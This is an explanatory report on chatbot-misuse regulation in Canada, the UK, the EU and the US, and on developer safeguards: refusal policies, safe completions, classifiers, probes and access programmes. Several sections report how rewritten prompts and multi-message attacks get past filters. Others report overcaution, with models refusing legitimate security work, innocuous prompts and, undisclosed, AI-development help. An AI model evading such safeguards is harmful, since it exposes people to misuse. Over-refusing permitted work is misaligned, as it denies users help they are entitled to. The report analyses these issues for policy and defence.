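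Bill C-34 also protects free expression unevenly. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* says that services need not do anything that unreasonably limits users' expression. The bill applies this exception to its social media duties and age checks, but not to the duty to reduce a chatbot's harmful content. The Commission would have to consider free expression when it writes regulations and guidelines, which is a weaker protection.

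The Safe Social Media Act is not law yet. In early December the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The Liberal government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments succeed. Most of the argument has been about the definition of hatred and a ban on social media accounts for children under 16, so the chatbot duties may pass with little change. After the House, the bill must still go through the Senate.

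Even after that, operators would have to wait for a regulator. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, quotes a Conservative MP who, citing government estimates, put the delay at 12 to 18 months or more. Geist, a critic of the bill, objects that it leaves dozens of key issues to future regulations. On that timetable, the chatbot duties may not have much effect before 2028.

### The gap in British law

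The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 does not cover every chatbot, because Parliament wrote it mainly for search engines and services where users share content with one another. According to the regulator Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a chatbot falls outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography.

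A company could therefore change its legal position by switching off web search, although the chatbot would be no less able to help a criminal. Ofcom faced this problem with xAI's chatbot, Grok. It investigated the social network X over sexualised images Grok had made, but in February 2026 it decided not to investigate xAI over the separate Grok app, according to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow. So the same image from the same model could fall inside or outside Ofcom's reach, depending on which product the user had opened.

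The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government the power to close the gap, and on 8 December the government began consulting on how to use it. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and ministers intend to put regulations before Parliament later that year, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The consultation also covers image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf.

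Companies newly brought under the Act would have to assess and reduce the risk that their service produces illegal material, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Ofcom can fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Act's list of priority offences includes fraud and firearms crimes, so the British approach could cover misuse that Bill C-34 omits. It may be hard to apply to fraud, though, because a single request often doesn't reveal the user's intent.

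### Duties to publish and report in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on chatbot misuse, but some states have passed laws that cover part of the problem. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, chiefly requires disclosure. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report whenever they release a new leading model. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

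SB 53 treats harm as catastrophic only if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model that gives expert help with a biological weapon could meet this definition, but a chatbot that helps one person plan a shooting normally would not. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The publicity would probably hurt the company more.

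New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model from 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 set penalties of $10 million and $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated lower amounts before signing it.

Other state laws deal with the conversations themselves. California's SB 243 and a New York law on AI companions require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. In California an injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, while New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day. Both laws concern harm to the user and don't require a similar protocol for users who threaten other people. Canada's crisis rule would cover both kinds of user.

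Some proposals, including the one from Florida's attorney general, would go further. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would bar AI companions for minors and make it a crime to offer a chatbot knowing that it encourages suicide or imminent violence, with a fine of up to $100,000. Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse.

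Presidents can act faster, but an executive order mainly instructs the government's own agencies. Executive Order 14390 of March 2026, for example, tells federal departments what to do about cyber-enabled fraud and gives chatbot developers no new duties. It matters to developers chiefly because more federal investigations could bring more requests for users' data. An order from December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which makes the future of the state rules less certain.

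### Voluntary promises

Many developers had made safety promises before any of these laws existed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies explaining when a model would be too dangerous to release. Anthropic's policy is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. The three policies work in roughly the same way. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, tests each new model for it, and promises stronger safeguards if the model has it.

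AI developers' own safety policies cover serious misuse in more detail than most statutes, but the companies can change them. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, so competition could weaken its commitments.

California's SB 53 makes some of these promises legally binding. A large developer that fails to follow its own published framework can now face a penalty. It may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty gives companies some reason to promise less, because a vague framework is easier to follow than an exact one.

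The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. The administration calls all AI "super intelligence". Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before the standards are set. Microsoft, DeepSeek and Character.AI, which all received the prosecutors' letter, are not among the six.

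A company that breaks a voluntary promise may still face legal trouble. If it advertises a safeguard it does not have, state officials can accuse it of deceiving consumers. Lawyers therefore have good reason to read a company's safety policy as carefully as its contracts.

### Exact rules and flexible ones

Some of these rules require a specific result or action, while others require "adequate" or "reasonable" measures. The Canadian crisis rule is of the first kind, since it requires the chatbot to interrupt when a user expresses a certain intention. An engineer can build a test for that, and a regulator can check compliance with a few dozen conversations.

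Exact rules become outdated, however. The Online Safety Act's categories made sense for social networks and search engines, but within a few years they treated some chatbots differently from others for no good reason. Thresholds based on the computing power used in training have a similar weakness, because as methods improve, a developer can build an equally dangerous model with less of it and may fall below the threshold. Bill C-34 could also become outdated. It covers chatbots on websites and applications, and arcanistzed points out that this may exclude a talking device.

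Flexible rules can cover new products and new kinds of attack, and they allow for the fact that every safeguard sometimes fails. Suppose that users of an image generator make 2,000 attempts a day to produce fake nudes, and its filters stop 99.5% of them. The other ten succeed, so an absolute ban would put the company in breach of the law ten times a day, however hard it tried. Under the EU's wording, a regulator must decide whether the filters are "reasonable and adequate" and whether they prevent the images "reliably", and the company cannot be sure it complies until there is a ruling.

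This uncertainty also affects users, because a cautious company may block far more than the law requires. It risks a large fine for blocking too little but usually none for blocking too much. The best remedy is probably a flexible duty in the statute, supported by exact guidance that the regulator can revise every year or two. The EU and Canada have both chosen roughly this arrangement. It depends on the guidance arriving in time, and the guidance on the nudification ban was late.

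### The argument over binding duties

Supporters of binding duties argue that companies have had long enough to regulate themselves. One witness told the Canadian committee that "twenty years of Big Tech's self regulation have failed", as MediaPolicy.ca reported. Regulation can also take effect before anyone dies, whereas a lawsuit leaves the family to seek compensation afterwards. A law binds every company, so a developer that spends heavily on safeguards need not fear rivals that spend nothing.

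The last argument is sound but limited, because a law can be enforced only against companies that a regulator can find and punish. Regulators already run into this limit with the nudification sites, and people who run open-weight models on their own computers are even harder to reach.

Technology companies and their associations object that detailed duties raise costs, that small firms can't afford lawyers in every state, and that fifty sets of state rules would be unworkable. Many prefer a single federal standard. The complaint about small firms is weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whose main duties apply only to very large developers. Companies also warn that broad rules would deprive lawful users of useful products. That warning deserves more weight, because vague duties and large fines encourage companies to block too much. MediaPolicy.ca describes a similar fear among the Canadian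 bill's critics, who call it censorship by proxy.

Much of the industry's lobbying concerns who will be exempt. In California, companies and their associations spent at least $2.5 million in the first half of 2025 lobbying against chatbot bills and similar measures, according to the campaign group Tech Oversight California. SB 243 became law with exemptions for customer service bots, some video game characters and certain voice assistants. The children's safety group Common Sense Media withdrew its support for the bill because it thought late changes were too friendly to industry. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence. He said the bill might lead to a total ban on minors using companion chatbots.

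Exempting chatbots by purpose is sensible in a law about emotional attachment, since few people become attached to an airline's booking assistant. Copying those exemptions into a law about crime would be riskier, because a customer service bot may run on the same general model as a famous chatbot, and a criminal who gets past its instructions could ask it for the same help.

### One chatbot in four places

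Harbour is an invented chatbot. An American company runs it on its own computers and sells it in the EU, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Harbour answers questions, searches the web and makes images. The company trained the model with more than 10^26 calculations, has signed the White House Accord and has annual revenue of $10 billion. The table gives the maximum penalties in dollars for a company with that revenue, ignoring exchange rates and minor duties.

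| Instrument | What Harbour's maker must do about misuse | Enforcer and highest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU nudification ban | Reliably prevent sexual images of real people without consent, and all child sexual abuse material | National authorities or AI Office; $700 million | In force since 2 December |
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | AI Office; $300 million | In force; fines possible since August |
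| Canada's Bill C-34 | Limit seven kinds of harmful content, interrupt conversations in a crisis, disclose its criteria for police reports | Digital Safety Commission; $300 million. Courts; $500 million for defying the Commission | Before a House of Commons committee |
| UK Online Safety Act | Assess and reduce the risk of illegal content | Ofcom; $1 billion | In force for Harbour because it searches the web |
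| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents | Attorney general; $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Attorney general; $1 million, then $3 million | Begins 1 January 2027 |
| California and New York companion laws | Keep a protocol for suicidal users, if Harbour counts as a companion | Users' lawsuits in California; attorney general in New York, $15,000 a day | In force |
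| White House Accord | Form a safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December | None | Voluntary |

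## Deciding what to refuse, and blocking it

Most of these laws require Harbour's maker to reduce a risk but don't specify how the chatbot should answer a particular question about guns, poisons or passwords, so the company must decide that itself. Developers usually write a policy first, then train the model to follow it, and add separate filters for when it doesn't.

### The written policy

OpenAI's policy is the Model Spec, which it calls its "formal framework for model behavior" (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Sexual material involving minors was the only content that the October 2025 version banned in every circumstance (OpenAI, 2025). Much of what criminals ask for comes under a separate rule on "information hazards", meaning detailed, actionable steps for doing something illegal or harmful. The rules on crime are probably much the same today, because an August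 2026 update mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and outdated guidance (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026).

When information has both lawful and harmful uses, ChatGPT should give neutral facts and leave out the instructions, calculations and strategy that would increase the risk. For example, it may explain what methamphetamine is and why it is dangerous, but it may not give the quantities and temperatures for making it, even to a historian. It may translate or summarise a dangerous text that the user supplies, because the user already has it.

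If the user's purpose is unclear, ChatGPT should assume the best and answer, unless another rule forbids the content. It should never ask about the purpose to decide whether to refuse. Once a user reveals a criminal purpose, however, ChatGPT should refuse to give even facts it would give anyone else. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT should calculate the volume of a sphere for someone who merely mentions a spherical bomb, but not for someone who wants to know how much explosive to buy. OpenAI's reason is that an answer would implicitly endorse the plan. The refusal doesn't keep the formula from the user, who could find it in any school textbook.

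Under OpenAI's refusal rules, a chatbot should list common shoplifting methods for a shopkeeper who asks, but should not tell a thief how to get away with shoplifting. OpenAI admits that people may misuse the shopkeeper's list, and relies on its usage rules and account bans to deal with that. Fraud and spam depend on what the user does with a text afterwards, so OpenAI handles them in much the same way, and its refusal rules do little to prevent fraud.

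### Drawing the line on dual-use requests

A developer can compare dual-use requests by the severity of the possible harm, the user's likely purpose, the level of detail in the answer, and how much of the answer is freely available. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) worked out such a method for requests about hacking in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*.

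They grade detail by how much of an attack the model would carry out. Checking a program for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and listing its vulnerabilities contributes a little. Writing code that exploits a vulnerability does the main technical work, and finding targets and running the code against them carries out nearly all of the attack. They judge availability by the expertise an answer shows, since a simple answer adds little to what a web search would give. They judge purpose by how often lawful users make such a request, regardless of what the user says. They also count the benefit to defenders.

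Severity can outweigh the other factors. Suppose one answer raises a thief's chance of stealing $10,000 by 10 percentage points, and another raises a terrorist's chance of causing $100 million of damage by 0.01 percentage points. The first answer adds $1,000 of expected harm, and the second adds $10,000. A developer can therefore reasonably refuse some fairly basic questions about pathogens while answering detailed ones about locks.

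Linder and colleagues disagree with OpenAI about how much a user's stated intent should count. They gave three leading models two requests for exactly the same actions, with different introductions. All three refused one and complied with the other. The researchers want models to decide based on the technical content, because criminals can hide their intent. But an admission of criminal intent is good evidence, since hardly any lawful user makes one, even though innocent explanations are weak evidence because anyone can invent them. A sensible policy would refuse people who admit criminal intent and judge everyone else mainly by what they ask for.

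### Refusing outright or answering safely

OpenAI used to train its models to either answer a request in full or refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how this approach can fail badly. The researchers used two wordings to ask o3, an older OpenAI model, for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance. It answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious.

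With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe completions", an approach that focuses on what the answer contains. The model answers harmless requests in full and gives only general guidance when details would be dangerous. If it can't safely give even partial help, it refuses, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives. The policy's threshold is "meaningful facilitation", meaning that an answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. For instance, the model answers a question about car thieves' most effective strategies with a broad overview of well-known methods, but it refuses to help a user who says he wants to blow up a building, even if he asks only for general information.

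Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3 on about 9,000 real ChatGPT requests on sensitive topics and had another model grade the answers. GPT-5's share of safe answers was nine percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use requests and ten points higher on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful. Among unsafe answers about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

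GPT-5 was a stronger model overall, so safe completions may explain only part of the improvement. The researchers also trained two models that differed only in their safety training, and asked people to compare their answers to 2,000 requests related to illicit behaviour. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. On openly criminal requests, however, the automatic grader rated the safe-completion model's answers as slightly less safe.

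The automatic helpfulness grades also exaggerate the benefit somewhat. A bare refusal scores 1 out of 4 by definition and safety advice scores 2, so a model can gain a point while still refusing. That can't explain the human reviewers' preference, though, because they chose the answer they found more helpful.

A general answer is not always better than a refusal, because several harmless overviews may add up to a plan. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more cautious method that keeps the refusal but steers the model to add an explanation and constructive options.

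### Three questions about guns

Suppose a father asks Harbour how to store a hunting rifle so that his children can't get at it. The subject is severe because guns can kill, but his purpose is plainly lawful and a detailed answer makes a death less likely, so Harbour should answer in full. A filter that reacted to the word "rifle" would do harm by blocking that answer.

Another user writes that a court has banned him from owning guns, and asks how to build one that the police can't trace. He has announced a crime, the harm could be fatal, and a useful answer would give the detailed steps that the policy forbids. Harbour should refuse, but it could still tell him that building the gun would be illegal, or suggest that he ask a lawyer whether he can challenge the ban.

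A third user asks whether he can buy a rifle without a background check. He may be a lawful buyer in a state that allows this, a journalist, or someone who knows he would fail the check. Harbour should explain which sales require a check and that people whom the law bars from owning guns may not buy one with or without a check. It should not recommend sellers who ask no questions or explain how to evade a required check. The law is public, so withholding it would hardly hinder a criminal, but it would inconvenience many lawful buyers. The prosecutors who wrote to the chatbot companies might still consider this answer too permissive.

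If the same user has just written that he wants to shoot his brother, Harbour should refuse to discuss the purchase at all. In OpenAI's example, a user says only "I want to shoot someone", and ChatGPT should encourage him to talk to somebody he trusts or seek professional help. OpenAI regards a bare refusal as a minor fault in this case, because it offers no help to an angry or desperate person.

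### Training the model to follow the policy

A written policy has no effect until a model is trained to follow it. Yuan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this in two stages. First, a model receives a request with the relevant part of the policy, reasons about the rules and writes an answer, and another model checks the results and discards unsafe ones. Second, OpenAI trains on the remaining examples with the policy text removed from the request, so that the model learns to apply the rules without being shown them.

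The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. For safe completions, the score is

reward = helpfulness × safety,

where both factors run from 0 to 1. Take the question about car thieves. A complete manual might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, which gives a reward of 0. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but might score only 0.1 for helpfulness, so its reward is 0.1. An overview of common methods, with advice on protecting a car, might score 0.7 and 1, for a reward of 0.7. Because the factors multiply, the model can't make up for a truly dangerous answer by being very helpful.

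Users can sometimes word their prompts to get around the behavior this training produces, so developers add filters that work separately from the model. When a researcher reported getting past Fable 5's refusals in 2026, Anthropic replied that this did not disable its critical safeguards, which are outside the model, according to SecurityWeek.

### Classifiers and probes

Anthropic described an early system of such filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The "constitution" was a written list of what the filters should allow and block, and an AI model used it to produce training examples. One filter read the user's request, and another read the answer as the model wrote it. The system made Claude refuse an additional 0.38% of a sample of ordinary conversations and increased the computation required by 23.7%.

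Anthropic's researchers replaced this design a year later. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that reads the request and answer together, because some answers look harmless without the request. Reading every exchange this way took 50% more compute than the old system, so they screened exchanges first with a probe that uses little compute.

The probe uses numbers that the model has to calculate anyway. For every token (a word or part of a word), the model produces many thousands of internal values, called activations. The probe multiplies each value by a weight that it learned in training, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

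p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the activations, w the weights and b a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. In training, the probe averages its scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that a single odd word doesn't trigger it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a medium-sized model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

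In the finished system, the probe checks every exchange and sends the suspicious ones, about 5.5%, to the classifier. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Using both helps because they make different mistakes. On about 7,000 stored attempts to get dangerous weapons information, the best probe alone let roughly 1.4% succeed, close to the small classifier's result, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

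*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because they closely resemble ordinary programming and security work. The probes read only the user's input. The system passes requests with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and uses Gemini to classify the rest. Older probes that averaged their score over the whole input missed 99% of attacks in very long inputs, so Google's design looks for the most suspicious short stretch instead. The probe Google selected missed 3% of those attacks.

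| System | Design | Harmful requests that got through | Other requests flagged | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | One classifier for requests, one for answers | 13 serious bypasses in 695,000 attempts, in a later test | 0.38% more conversations refused | Adds 23.7% |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Probe on everything, classifier on 5.5% | 1 serious bypass in 198,000 attempts | 0.05% of all requests | 3.5% of the old system's cost |
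| Kramár and colleagues, probe alone | Probe on requests | 8.6% of short attacks, 26.3% of those spread over several messages | 0.7% of ordinary requests, 6.7% of harmless security questions | Less than 1/10,000 of a language model classifier's |
| Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | Language model reads every request | 8.6% of short attacks, 13.5% of those spread over several messages | 0.3% of ordinary requests, 14.1% of harmless security questions | A second model's work on every request |

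Anthropic and Google measured different things, so their figures aren't directly comparable, even though Anthropic's look far better. Anthropic's filters covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few lawful users discuss in detail. Anthropic counted a method as a "serious bypass" if it got useful answers to more than five of eight test questions. One of 198,000 attempts succeeded by that standard, but most attempts were steps in trial and error, so the result doesn't mean that the system stopped 197,999 harmful requests.

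The improvement over Anthropic's earlier systems is also less certain than it appears in the table. At the old design's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious bypasses on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The old wrongful refusal rate of 0.38% represents only about 19 of 5,000 sampled conversations. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the old design on real traffic, it refused 0.073% of requests, close to the new system's 0.05%. The reduction in computation is much clearer.

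Kramár and colleagues also got their best results by combining the methods. A probe that passed only uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap, so the gain in accuracy may be due to chance. Still, Google was convinced enough to use probes in its public products.

### What it costs to check everything

Suppose Harbour's maker spends $100 million a year on the computing that answers its users. A classifier that adds 25% to the cost of every exchange would cost another $25 million. The company could instead run a probe that adds 1% to every exchange and sends 5% of exchanges on to the classifier. The added cost would be

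1% + (5% × 25%) = 1% + 1.25% = 2.25%,

or $2.25 million.

The drawback is that the classifier never checks requests the probe lets through. Suppose users make 1,000 harmful requests, and the classifier alone would stop 950. If the probe flags 900 and the classifier stops 95% of those, they stop 855 in total. The company saves almost $23 million but answers 95 more harmful requests than it would with the classifier alone.

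The company can recover most of this loss by making the probe more sensitive. If the probe sends 10% of exchanges to the classifier, the added cost rises to 3.5%. It might then flag 980 of the harmful requests, and the system would stop 931. The probe will also send on more harmless exchanges, but their users won't notice unless the system blocks them after the second check. A probe that refused requests by itself would need much stricter settings. The 76 additional refusals surely justify the extra $1.25 million if the requests involve biological weapons, but may not if they involve fraudulent letters.

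### Why harmful requests get through

A filter cannot determine a user's intent from the request alone. A nurse and a poisoner may ask about a dangerous dose in the same words, and interpreting those words more accurately will not distinguish them. Safe completions reduce this problem by limiting the detail that either of them gets, but the nurse may need that detail.

Danger can also build up over a long conversation, as OpenAI acknowledged in April 2026. Google's probe missed about three times as many attacks when they developed over several messages. Linder and colleagues warn that many requests that each contribute little can together produce a serious attack, and that a rule for judging single requests can't prevent this. They cite a 2025 espionage campaign in which, by Anthropic's account, suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude against roughly thirty organisations.

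Anthropic has since added a check on whole conversations, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each answer, Claude follows a short instruction to state whether the conversation involves a harmful request, of what kind, and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with another AI system, so they don't count harmful conversations that both systems missed. Because the check runs after each answer, it can't block that answer, but it can alert the company's reviewers.

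Finally, people who look for jailbreaks word their requests to hide the purpose from a filter. When Kramár and colleagues had another model rewrite harmful requests to make them less obvious, their selected probe missed 42% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. They concluded that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Developers can block a specific jailbreak technique once they know about it. After a jailbreak of Fable 5 led to US export controls, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure applies only to this technique, and attackers will look for others. Anthropic also said the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

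### Harmless users who get blocked

Security professionals have the most reason to complain about refusals, because they study attacks to stop them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from a competition in which American students defend computer networks against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose, yet the models refused 12.2% of them. The refusal rate was 43.8% for securing a system against attack and 34.3% for analysing malware, but zero for reading through activity logs.

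Words such as "exploit" or "payload" made a refusal almost three times as likely. Explaining that they had permission did not help the students either. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, against 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the explanations from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the difference did not arise only because permission came up more often in sensitive requests. They suspect that the models had learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. There is some reason to distrust these claims, since an attacker can make them too, but this leaves honest defenders with no useful way to explain themselves. Developers can deal with this better by checking users' identities in advance than by judging what they type.

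The study tested three models from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Campbell and colleagues also counted vague or evasive answers as refusals, so the share of flat refusals was lower than 12.2%. Even so, a defender's chance of getting help depended a good deal on which company's product they used. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 only 6.6%.

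Users still complain that newer models refuse too much. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, one security researcher wrote that it "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*). *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) describes other customers' reports that the model refused ordinary messages.

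Anthropic had warned at the release that it had set the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It said they acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and it promised to reduce false positives as quickly as it could. That ceiling is a hundred times the 0.05% that its researchers had measured for the weapons filters, though the figures aren't directly comparable, because a session may contain many requests and Fable 5's safeguards cover more subjects, including hacking. The gap still shows that a very low rate for one filter is a poor guide to the experience of using the whole product.

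Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI without telling users when the limits applied. It soon reversed this decision and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff." It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. A hidden restriction can leave a user with a poor answer that he believes is the model's best, whereas a visible refusal, though annoying, lets him know to look for help elsewhere.

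Google's research shows how a developer can build such choices into a filter's settings. To decide how suspicious a request must be before the filter flags it, Kramár and colleagues weighted each kind of mistake: 50 for flagging an ordinary request, 5 for missing an attack, and 2 for flagging a harmless question about security. The heavy penalty for flagging ordinary requests makes sense, because attacks are rare and even a small error rate would affect many people. But flagging a harmless security question counts only one twenty-fifth as much, so the filter will tend to err at the expense of security professionals who repair software.

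In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior software engineer describes asking Claude to look for security problems in his own product. Claude found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. Anthropic offers exemptions for cybersecurity work, but he objects that applicants must wait several working days, hand over an identity document and give up any special limits on how long the company keeps their data, with no guarantee of approval.

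## Deciding who gets access, and what criminals can use instead

The software engineer who objected to Anthropic's exemption process had encountered a safeguard that depends on who the user is. A filter can't distinguish a nurse from a poisoner who uses the same words, but a company that has checked who its users are can give the nurse a fuller answer and can identify the other user if they poison someone. However, these checks require lawful users to spend time and share personal data, and a criminal whom one company turns away may find another tool.

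### From anonymous use to an approved purpose

| What the company requires | What it stops | Whom it shuts out | Data it gathers | How people evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (anonymous use) | Only what the filters catch | Nobody | Conversations and network addresses | No need |
| An account | Some casual abuse, because the company has something to ban | People who want to stay anonymous | Email address or phone number, history of use | New accounts |
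| Payment details | Large numbers of free accounts | People without a bank card or the money | Name, card and billing address | Stolen cards or stolen access |
| An age check | Riskier answers to children | Adults whom the check misjudges | An estimate from behaviour, a selfie or a document | An adult's account |
| Proof of identity | Anonymous crime and an easy return after a ban | People without valid documents, or with good reason to hide | Identity document, often a photograph of the face | Borrowed or stolen identities |
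| Approval of a purpose | Access to dangerous capabilities without a professional need | Beginners, hobbyists and new firms | Employer, qualifications, description of the work | False descriptions, dishonest employees, hijacked accounts |

Age checks do the least against crime, because most criminals are adults. They let a company set stricter rules for teenagers, and OpenAI also excludes individuals under 18 from its programme for security professionals.

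Proof of identity is a much bigger demand. Suppose Harbour has 50 million users, of whom 5,000 are fraudsters, and its maker asks everybody for a passport or driving licence. If 4% of users have no valid document or refuse to show it, Harbour loses about 2 million users. Even if the check stopped every fraudster, it would turn away roughly 400 lawful users for each one. Some would be refugees without papers, or dissidents who don't want a foreign company to hold a copy of their passport. The company would also have to guard a collection of documents that identity thieves would want to steal. Such checks are better reserved for the few capabilities that could do great harm.

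Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares access programmes for security work with the "know your customer" rules that require banks to verify a customer's identity before opening an account. Banks also monitor what customers do afterwards, because someone with a genuine passport may still have criminal aims, and AI developers have to monitor their users for the same reason.

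### Bans, returning users and appeals

A banned user can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did. To recognise people who return, a company can compare new accounts with banned ones by payment details, device, network address and style of work. Innocent people can match a banned account on any of these. Students at one university may share a network address, and a family may share a bank card, so a company that bans on a single match will punish some users for what others did.

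Some criminals use other people's access instead of opening their own accounts. Anthropic found that members of the ShinyHunters extortion group stole AI access keys during their break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A thief using a stolen key looks like a paying customer to the AI company. Anthropic now requires the security professionals in its access programme to replace their keys at least every seven days. This would have limited the group's use of the stolen key to one week at most, unless it could also steal the new key.

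Because these methods make mistakes, users need a way to appeal. OpenAI lets banned users appeal, and Anthropic lets rejected applicants to its security programme try again after seven days. An appeal works best if the company explains what the user did wrong, but a real criminal also learns from the explanation what to avoid. Companies therefore tend to keep considerable discretion. Anthropic says it may narrow or withdraw access to the programme at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

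### How companies rationed hacking ability in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview but declined to offer it to the public. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and it wanted defenders to repair as much as possible first. Through the Project Glasswing programme, it gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They received up to $100 million in free usage.

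OpenAI took a more open approach. In February it had started a programme for security professionals, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). A week after the Glasswing announcement, it said it would expand the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Members get fewer refusals, and those who pass further checks can use models trained to be more permissive. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI argued that no central body could sensibly or fairly choose which defenders get such tools.

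OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of what each level of access changes. A user asks for code that demonstrates a published vulnerability, to check that a fix worked. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a program that looks for affected versions. For a verified defender, the same model writes the demonstration. When the user then asks the model to try the code on a live server, only GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, complies. The request looks the same whether or not the user has permission to test that server, so OpenAI has to rely on vetting and later monitoring.

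On 9 June Anthropic released a Mythos-class model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for the public, has extra filters, and Claude Mythos 5, for approved organisations, is the same underlying model with some of those filters lifted. When Fable's filters detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model by distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that Opus lacks the reasoning ability to complete the riskiest of these requests.

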